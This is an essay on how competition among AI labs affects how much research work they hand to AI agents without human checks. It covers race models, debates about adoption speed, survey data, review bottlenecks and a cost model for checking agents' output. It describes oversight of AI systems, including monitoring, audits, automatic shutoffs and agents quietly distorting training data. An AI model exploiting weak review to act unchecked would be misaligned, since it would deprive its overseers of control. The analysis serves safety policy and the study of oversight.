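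Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about their relative strength. A team that doesn't know where it stands might be the strongest, so it has something to lose by being careless. If it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has more reason to take risks.

Nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for the AI industry, so these percentages are not forecasts. Another limitation is that each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, without seeing what the others chose. Knowledge may help when labs can watch their rivals and respond.

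### Does it matter how many rivals there are?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 University of Chicago paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic.

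As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do this because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The two labs at *L* = 550 are in much the same position.

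The critical number of firms also determines how extra resources affect risk. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can lower the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it raises the risk when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small group of labs less safe, even though the same limit would reduce the risk in a larger industry.

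Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how much its AI may do independently, which makes it the closest of these models to the question of research autonomy. A catastrophe happens if the most independence any player allows exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Two developers produce worse outcomes than one, and generally worse outcomes than three or more. This is because allowing slightly more independence is less likely to win the race when there are more competitors, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player.

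In one of Polborn's examples, the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. If strength matters moderately in deciding the winner, the formula gives about a 7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 4% to 5% with five. If a small advantage is nearly decisive, those figures rise to 42% and 32%. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which every player drops all restrictions, because once one player has done so, the danger is at its maximum and a rival that holds back only reduces its own chance of winning.

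Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that the effect of adding labs also depends on where the danger comes from. If the total danger stays the same as labs join, each lab is responsible for a smaller part of it and races harder. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, though total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

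The models support the claim that a developer with a close rival takes more risk than it would alone. They give less support to the broader claim that more competitors always mean less safety, which is too strong. The first claim is enough for the argument about racing labs, which requires only one close rival.

### Three assumptions about the stakes

All of this assumes that safety slows a lab down. To see how much depends on it, let a lab that delegates freely expect *w* of the prize against a cautious rival, instead of 80. Caution is then better once

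*L* > 20(*w* − 50).

The threshold falls from 600 to 200 at *w* = 60. At *w* = 50, a lab gains nothing by delegating freely, so any risk is a reason to avoid it. If agents' mistakes waste more time than skipping checks saves, *w* drops below 50 and competition favors the careful lab.

Many people in the field think that safety slows development, an effect sometimes called the "alignment tax". Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites the closing of safety teams at major labs as a sign that the labs are trying to minimize this tax. That is weak evidence, since a company can close a team for other reasons or move its work elsewhere. Some safety work also makes an agent more useful, because a researcher who can trust an agent not to invent data has less to check.

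The models also assume that the winner takes most of the prize. Polborn shows that if a small advantage is decisive enough, nobody holds back, even when the prize is tiny compared with the possible loss. Gan varies this assumption in a model with three labs. The baseline uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that an 18-month race would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. If being early matters half as much for winning, the labs cut the share of their computing power used to make models more capable from 50% to 8%, and the risk falls to 49%. If it matters twice as much, they put everything they can into capability, and the risk rises to 81%.

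Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs choose the 50% share, so the model cannot be evidence that real labs race because of the prize. It is more useful for separating the effect of the prize from the effect of harm to others that a lab leaves out of its calculation. The prize explains 91% or 39% of the extra risk from racing, depending on which of the two factors one removes first, and the average is 65%. If the race carries a 25% risk instead, the average falls to 44%. Labs could therefore go too fast even with no prize for being early, because each bears only part of the harm.

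The value of an early lead in AI is unclear. Customers can switch to a better model, which makes being second less of a disadvantage. But if a lab's agents speed up its own research, a small lead could grow into one that nobody can close. Being second can even be an advantage, because a firm can learn from its rivals' experiments. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may wait too long to deploy AI for this reason, but that an advantage to moving first can also make them deploy it too early.

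The models also usually assume that labs judge the danger correctly. In the two-lab example, a lab limits delegation only if the chance of disaster multiplied by its cost, *L*, exceeds 30. A lab that believes its agents add a 1% risk instead of 5% will delegate freely until *L* reaches 3,000. In Polborn's model, the player who cares most about winning sets the level of risk for everyone, so one lab with unusual priorities can undo the caution of the rest.

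The size of *L* also depends on whose loss it measures. A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If its value is the 50 it expects from the prize, *L* is at most 50, far below 600, and its shareholders have no financial reason to be cautious. A chief executive who thinks a disaster could kill everyone may put *L* far higher. Whether competition leads to recklessness therefore depends partly on whether the people in charge act on their company's potential loss or on everyone's.

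### When labs can respond to each other

Labs make this choice repeatedly. Suppose that the two labs face the same decision every few months, with *L* = 200, and that they would survive a disaster. Each stays cautious until the other delegates freely, and then delegates freely in every later round. The first lab to delegate freely gains 20 in that round, because it gets 70 instead of 50, but loses 20 in every later round, because both labs then get 30. Both labs stay cautious if they care at least half as much about each round as about the one before it.

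The threat of retaliation is less effective at keeping labs cautious if a lab can hide what it is doing. If its rival needs four rounds to notice, caution lasts only if each round matters at least 84% as much as the one before. The threat fails completely if a lab expects no later rounds, for instance because the winner would gain a permanent advantage, since the lab then has no reason to fear retaliation.

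*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a fuller version of this problem. Two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of their top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single disaster rate that summarizes how dangerous racing would be.

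- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety, because either would gain by racing ahead.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but racing at full speed whatever happens is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would rather keep pace with safety, but a firm gains nothing by slowing down if its rival races. Both can end up racing, which is worse for them, because each expects the other to race. Faster progress in safety and more patience both make restraint easier to sustain.

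Secrecy makes restraint harder here too. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's AI models only after release. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and at moderate levels of danger, restraint breaks down once the delay is long enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could help by reporting progress earlier. Their analysis probably understates the problem for AI research because they assume that unreleased AI models produce neither profit nor danger. A lab's agents can speed up its research, and could do harm, long before release.

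This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge increases the danger. But in their model, a team that learns how strong its rivals are can only change how much risk it takes itself, whereas firms that meet repeatedly can also learn whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain and respond if it has not.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and neither of the two firms is sure that the other is rational. If they learn of each other's actions too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If they learn fast enough, they always stop eventually, but each would like to stop second. As the newsletter Import AI (2026) pointed out, better monitoring can at first make early stopping harder at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped. Monitoring helps again once detection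 is fast enough.

A large lead can also reverse the result, even without cooperation. Suppose one of the two labs is so far ahead that free delegation by either would shift only 5 points of the prize instead of 30. At *L* = 200, a lab that delegated freely would still lose 10 points, so both labs prefer to be careful. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, Δ/*e*, the leader likewise takes full precautions once its lead is at least as large as *e*. OpenBrain's three-month lead in *AI 2027* does not have this effect, perhaps because it is too small.

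Without such a lead, labs might try to reach an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, one lab acting alone does not achieve much. If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule holding all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%. Publishing every capability finding immediately would have the same effect, because no lab could get ahead, but real labs publish late and keep a lot to themselves.

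Whether an agreement needs penalties depends on the kind of game. In the original example with *L* = 200, a lab gains 20 by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than 40 to deter this. Suppose instead that *L* is 800 and that a second lab delegating freely adds no further danger, perhaps because both labs' agents share the same flaw. Each lab gets 50 if both are cautious and 10 if neither is. If only one delegates freely, it gets 40 and the cautious lab loses 20. Each lab then does best by doing what the other does, so it will keep its promise without a penalty if it has good reason to believe that its rival will too.

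*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between countries to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that nobody raced and would race only if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman reason that if superintelligence were powerful enough to be worth racing for, losing control of it or provoking a war over it would threaten the survival of the country that built it. They think inspectors could verify an agreement not to race because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian uses of AI. Delegation to AI agents inside a lab would be harder to verify, because the same agents may write code for ordinary products and for the next model, and an inspector who counts chips would not learn whether anyone had read the agents' work before the lab used it.

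## The argument that organizations adopt new technology slowly

In the models of a technology race, a lab can change how much it delegates just by deciding to. Most organizations take much longer, because people have to learn where a new tool is reliable and then rearrange their work around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a case based on this delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count important technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they expect its largest effects on the economy and society to take decades.

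### Why a better model does not change work overnight

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to firms' structure and the law. A breakthrough speeds up invention at once, but a hospital still has to wait until somebody builds a product, and then it has to decide whether to buy the product and learn how to work with it.

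Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, the two had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic shows why buyers might be wary of anything more complex. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

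Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem the "capability-reliability gap", the distance between what a system can do and what it does dependably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself to play chess better than any human in a few hours, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could not let them practice freely on public roads. The essay describes the same gap as a major barrier to useful AI agents. Another obstacle is that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry and sometimes in each company.

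The essay applies this argument to AI research only briefly. It notes that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and considers it more likely that automation will keep growing gradually than that it will jump when recursive self-improvement begins. It also suggests that the field may slow itself down by crowding around popular ideas, as it did when it neglected neural networks for decades. It cites an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. If this holds for AI research, agents that mostly produced more papers of the usual sort would not speed it up much.

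### What happened when factories bought electric motors

The main historical evidence is the electrification of factories. According to the economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories worked. A typical factory had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor's ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

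The first factories to buy large motors used them to replace the engine and left everything else alone. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Changes like this could not save much, because fuel was usually only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and a few gave every machine its own motor. With no shafts overhead, they could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and run cranes anywhere in the building. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor who summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901, found that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers.

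These gains came from reorganizing the factory, so a manufacturer who only bought a motor did not get them. Reorganization spread slowly. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Some engineers still defended the group system in 1926. The effect on productivity also came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster.

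Manufacturers waited partly because they lacked ideas, but David and Wright attribute much of the slow adoption before the 1920s to the fact that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and in the 1920s higher wages and a good climate for investment gave owners more reason to build new plants. The delay therefore depended heavily on how long the old equipment lasted and how much it cost to replace.

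### How many firms use AI, and how much

The most representative current figures for the United States come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which splits about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share had reached 24.6% by early October, up from 17.3% the previous November. Older figures are lower partly because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI in any business function.

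That growth is not obviously slow. If AI use followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies and kept up the pace of those eleven months, it would rise from 25% to 78% of firms in a little under five years. Electric motors took twenty years to make the same rise. However, the figure for motors measures the share of machinery that ran on electricity, whereas the bureau counts a shop that used a chatbot once to write an advertising slogan the same as a company that depends on AI all day.

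Most firms that use AI seem to use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes extra survey questions that the U.S. Census Bureau asked from November 2025 to early 2026. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with existing tasks. About 117,000 businesses responded, but that was only about 10% of those asked, so the results could be wrong if AI users were more or less likely than other firms to respond. In the same data, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

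Other surveys show much higher rates of use, but the use is still shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of the firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Of nearly 10,000 German employees surveyed by Schlenker, Tisch and Wischniewski (2026), 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in one spending platform's data paid for AI in September 2026, but notes that paying for a tool does not establish that anyone used it.

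None of these figures measures delegation. Much of what they count would be AL1 or AL2 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person does the work with some help. McKinsey, a consulting firm, came closer by asking about agents, which it defined as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents in at least one function, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. The overall share did not exceed 12% in any function.

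The survey's 1,719 respondents are not a representative sample of firms, and a company can scale up its agents while a person still approves every step. However, about 6% of respondents reported large financial benefits from AI, and, as with the factories, their organizations had redesigned the way they worked instead of adding AI to existing routines.

### Do frontier labs resemble ordinary firms?

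An average across all firms is a poor guide to a frontier lab, because AI use is higher in the kinds of firm that have more in common with one. In U.S. Census Bureau figures for May 2026, about 14% of retailers used AI, compared with about 40% of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees, across all sectors, were using AI by October. Tinkoff and colleagues found that technology companies were much more likely than others to use agents in software engineering.

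In the history of electrification, General Electric is a closer comparison to an AI company than the average factory is. Devine thinks its plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large one to give each group of machines its own motor. By 1892 the plant had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Even in 1899, electricity drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. General Electric made motors, so its engineers understood them and the company needed no persuading that they worked. This helped it adopt motors early but did not show it the best way to use them. It started with the group arrangement, and the better system of one motor per machine took longer to gain acceptance.

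A frontier lab has the same advantages. Its researchers can use a model before outsiders can buy it, and when the model fails at a task in their work, the lab can train the next one on similar tasks. Its staff include many of the people who best understand what these systems can and cannot do.

A lab also escapes some of the delays that the essay describes. It needs little outside approval to let an agent run experiments on its own computers, whereas a medical device company needs a regulator's permission before it can sell a product to hospitals. Much of a lab's work is in software, where an agent can test a hundred versions of a program overnight. This work is more like AlphaZero's practice games than like driving, at least for tasks with a clear automatic test. A lab's equivalent of the old factory is largely code and working habits, which it can change without waiting for a building to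 wear out.

Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that they never claimed invention would be slow. They write that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit, because the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. For the same reason, they worry less about a race to develop AI methods than about a race to deploy AI applications. But this distinction is hard to maintain when AI agents do the research. A lab that lets an agent edit training data or manage a computing cluster is deploying an AI application, even if no customer ever uses it. This is known as internal deployment. The dangers that *AI 2027* describes inside OpenBrain come from internal deployment, so Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for worrying about deployment also apply to research done by AI agents.

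### The limits that remain inside a lab

Labs still face some of the usual obstacles to adopting new technology. The clearest example is review, which is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. But unlike a factory owner with an old building, a lab can remove this limit within a day by changing its policy to let agents merge their own code.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this temptation can be strong. They write that requiring a person to approve every decision usually removes so much of the benefit that either the person becomes "a rubber stamp" or a less safe competitor wins. This is close to Cotra's argument about the burden of checking everything. Narayanan and Kapoor propose oversight that does not depend on constant approval, including audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and giving a system only the access its task requires. They also expect companies to keep control of AI because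 poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That claim is about the drawbacks of delegation for a lab, and it could be true however quickly labs adopt AI.

Trust is also likely to take time to build, because the people who work with an agent have to find out which of its results they can rely on. Manufacturers who had learned to organize a factory around electric motors could use that knowledge for decades, but labs replace their models every few months, so a researcher may have only just learned where a model goes wrong when a different one takes its place. Testing each new model afresh will slow delegation. A lab in a hurry may instead assume it can trust the new model as much as the old one, in which case frequent replacement makes over-delegation more likely.

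Agents would also need tacit knowledge to take over research. Engineers may never have written down their rules of thumb for large training runs, and judgment about which questions are worth studying is even harder to put into words. But labs keep unusually good records of their work in code, experiment logs and conversations between researchers and agents. Anthropic has already used such records to test its models' research judgment, and a lab could also train models on them. Setting the direction of a whole research program is harder to learn from records, because labs make fewer such decisions and can take a year to find out whether one was right.

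Computing power is a firmer limit. Agents can propose far more experiments than a lab has chips to run, and running the agents takes up chips that the lab could use for training or for paying customers. A full-sized training run takes just as long whether a person or an agent designed it. Limited computing power slows research, but it does not require people to do any particular share of the work. A lab short of computing power could still let agents make every decision about how to use it.

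Together, these limits make a delay of months or a few years more plausible than one of decades, though only evidence from the labs themselves can settle how long it is. Some of the limits would hold up better than others in a race, because a lab's leaders cannot choose to end a chip shortage but can relax review and extend trust whenever a rival gets close. Organizational slowness therefore offers the least protection against over-delegation where people most need time to check. A slow handover is not necessarily prudent either, since a lab could take ten years to remove its last human reviewer and still do so on too little evidence.

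### Where the two sides agree

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that the comparison with past technologies will soon stop being useful. It predicts that AI will probably enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. This reply depends on how quickly the labs automate their own work, so slow adoption by hospitals and retailers would not count against it.

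Both sides later wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with Kokotajlo and Lifland among the co-authors. In July 2025, some of the people involved had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The article, published in the magazine Asterisk that November, sets out what they agreed on.

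The *AI 2027* group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will remain a broadly normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will hold the process back, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about how it would be developed. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can emerge only through a long process of learning from use in the real world, while the *AI 2027* group thinks progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

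In Asterisk, the two sides agree on several points about how much people should delegate to AI. They hold that alignment is unsolved and that evaluations often fail to detect misalignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centers and technology companies. They also think that a rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and that governments should watch for one. So Narayanan and Kapoor would not be comfortable with a lab that let its agents run the research program unsupervised, although they consider it much less likely than Kokotajlo does that this would lead to superintelligence.

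### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In Asterisk, they accept that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if strong AGI arrives and enters use within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. A commenter on a forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reports that Narayanan said in an interview that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

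The article gives no comparable test for the *AI 2027* side, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen have revised their forecasts. Between April and November 2025, their median dates for strong AGI moved two to four years later, partly because of events in the meantime. In 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier again. All the co-authors say they want to find measurements that could distinguish the two futures in advance and are working on some.

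A reader of the article asked whether the world would still be in normal territory if, by 2027, AI did 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research, including writing code and running experiments, but people were still essential for new ideas. By the co-authors' shared reasoning it probably would, because the human part of the work would hold back the rest. If the automated share then rose close to 100%, hardly any speedup in research would be strong evidence against the *AI 2027* group's view, and a dramatic acceleration would be equally strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

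## The argument that unreliable agents cost a lab more than they gain it

A lab that quickly adopts AI agents may still have a selfish reason to watch them closely. If an agent's mistakes hurt the lab more than its speed helps, a lab that wants to win will check the agent's work and leave to people whatever it cannot check. Careful labs would then have a competitive advantage, and one premise of the argument about racing labs, that fewer human checks mean faster progress, would be false.

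Mistakes in research waste time and computing power because later work builds on them. Suppose an agent compares two ways of filtering training data by training a small model on each. A bug that an hour of checking at the start could have caught lets one model see the test questions during training, so the worse filter appears to win. The comparison may have used little computing power, but the next dozen experiments, and perhaps a full-sized training run, start from that filter. When the new model disappoints, researchers have to work backward through weeks of results to find the cause, then decide which of those results they can still trust.

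OpenAI similarly describes its own research as a process in which capabilities advance when every step goes right, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Small error rates therefore compound. If a project has ten steps that depend on one another and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole project succeeds only about 60% of the time, and with twenty steps, about 36%. Agents can also spend a lot of money while making mistakes. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

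A lab that takes these problems seriously will delegate work according to how well it can check the results. It might let an agent speed up a program, because a test can show within minutes whether the program runs faster and still gives the right answers. It would hesitate to let an agent choose which line of research gets a year of the lab's computing time, because it might not know until the year is over whether the agent chose well.

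### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor make the general case in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect market forces to be the main reason companies stay in control of AI, since errors are bad for business. They think companies will be reluctant to remove people from a process, because doing so makes the process harder to understand and control, which adds risk.

Their main example is the self-driving car industry. Waymo was known for expanding cautiously and voluntarily publishing safety information, and it had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Regulators revoked its license, and it was about to shut down when the essay appeared in April 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accused of using its customers as test drivers, was facing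 lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though it was too early to tell how much these would cost the company. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was a cause of success, not merely correlated with it.

Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides their attitude to safety. More importantly, Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its license, not because customers rejected it, so the example shows how self-interest works when a regulator can shut a company down. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation small but helpful, yet they also describe the threat of losing a license as a constant check on these companies. A lab doesn't face that threat when it lets an agent edit its training data, because it needs no license to do so.

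The essay itself contains several examples of markets failing to reward safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies have competed at the expense of safety in many industries, including garment making, meatpacking, mining and steamboats. In their account, companies did this because they could push the cost of accidents onto workers and customers, and they stopped once regulation made them bear it themselves. They add the recent case of social media, where competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms and market forces did not protect the public.

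Self-driving cars and social media differ partly in how easily people can trace harm to its source. When a self-driving car hits someone, people know whose car it was, but researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do. Agents' mistakes inside a lab can be like either case. A lab will probably notice within a day if an agent deletes a dataset, but if the agent slightly distorts the data for the next model, people may never connect that model's odd behavior with an edit made months earlier. The lesson from self-driving cars therefore applies much better to mistakes that are easy to trace, such as the deleted dataset.

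### What Anthropic's staff were willing to delegate

Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from staff at a lab who limited what they delegated to AI without anyone ordering them to. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, staff used Claude in 59% of their daily work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work.

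The interviews help explain the gap. Staff tended to give Claude tasks that were easy to check or where a mistake would matter little, such as writing throwaway debugging code. One person praised it for anything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort." Staff usually handled high-level design themselves, as well as decisions that depended on knowing how the organization worked. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way," the kind of idea a talented beginner might suggest and only an experienced person would recognize as a problem.

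Most people reported saving time, but some spent significantly longer on work they did with Claude because they had to clean up its code or understand code they had not written. The people who saved time may have chosen tasks they could verify quickly. An engineer who loses an afternoon to an agent's bad code has an obvious reason to delegate less of that kind of work, even without a safety policy.

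The survey has some weaknesses as evidence. Answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Anthropic also notes that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others may have allowed light oversight. The best models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

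Even in 2025, staff were delegating more as they came to trust the agent. Between February and August, Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input in each transcript rose on average from about 10 to 21. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and now for the daily commute, trusting that it had considered every option. This kind of trust comes from experience of things going well, so it is a reasonable guide only to failures that people notice.

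Staff also worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose those skills if Claude does the coding. Some engineers deliberately practiced without it. A lab could make a series of sensible decisions to delegate and still end up with fewer people who can tell when it has delegated too much.

### Review as the bottleneck

By 2026, agents were producing code so quickly that checking it had become a much larger part of the work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their value. But reviewers have to read low-value code too. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need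 the entire working day to review eight times as much with the same care.

Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, the computing rule behind the earlier calculation of how much a lab gains by dropping review. In response, the company has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it joins the shared code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer adds protection. But it would have missed the rest, so on this evidence it is a poor replacement for human review.

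The bottleneck supports the self-interest argument in one respect. Anthropic kept human review while it was slowing the company down, and a company that thought mistakes did it little harm would have had little reason to do so. But as agents get faster, a lab gives up more progress by waiting for review, and the argument works only if the harm from mistakes grows as fast.

### When checking pays for itself

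An illustrative example of how a lab might weigh these costs uses only one real number, a success rate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Suppose a task like this costs $300 if a researcher does it by hand. An agent attempts it for $30. Checking the result costs another $60 and misses one failure in ten, and the researcher redoes the task by hand whenever the check finds a failure. Let *L* be the lab's loss from a failure that nobody catches. The agent fails 54% of the time, so delegating with checks costs on average

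30 + 60 + (0.54 × 0.9 × 300) + (0.54 × 0.1 × *L*) = 235.8 + 0.054*L*.

This is less than $300 if *L* is below about $1,190. Delegating without checks costs $30 + 0.54*L* and is the cheapest option if *L* is below about $423.

A lab that cared only about its own costs would therefore skip checking a rough chart that one person will glance at, where a failure might cost $100. It would check an experiment that others will build on, where a failure might cost $800. Even if nobody required it to be careful, it would not use the agent to change the final training data if a mistake there would cost $50,000.

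The example assumes that the researcher never makes mistakes and that the check never rejects good work. It also treats every task outside the 46% as a complete failure, although a little human help might have made some of them succeed.

The same invented costs give very different results at other success rates:

| Agent's success rate | Cheapest to delegate without checks | Cheapest to delegate with checks | Cheapest to do by hand |
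|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | *L* below $360 | Never | *L* above $360 |
| 46% | *L* below $423 | $423 to $1,190 | *L* above $1,190 |
| 75% | *L* below $567 | $567 to $5,700 | *L* above $5,700 |
| 90% | *L* below $967 | $967 to $18,300 | *L* above $18,300 |

At a success rate of 25%, the agent fails so often that checking its work and redoing the failures costs more than doing everything by hand. As agents improve, a lab can delegate more important work, but it also stops checking some work it used to check. For example, if an uncaught failure on a task costs the lab $900, the lab checks the task at a 46% success rate, and uncaught failures cost it an average of $49 per task. At 90%, the lab saves money by skipping the check, but the average loss from uncaught failures rises to $90 because every failure now goes uncaught, even though the agent fails less than a fifth as often.

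A close rival doesn't necessarily lead the lab to check less. Suppose the race doubles the value of staff time, so that checking and redoing work both cost twice as much. If the loss from a failure stays the same, the lab skips checks on tasks with losses of up to about $847 instead of $423. But if that loss is also mostly wasted staff time, it doubles too, and the lab checks the same tasks as before. This is a good reply to the claim that racing labs will simply stop checking, but it applies only to mistakes that slow the lab down. For mistakes that cause other kinds of harm, the race makes checking more expensive without increasing the lab's loss from a failure.

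### Harm that the lab does not pay for or does not see

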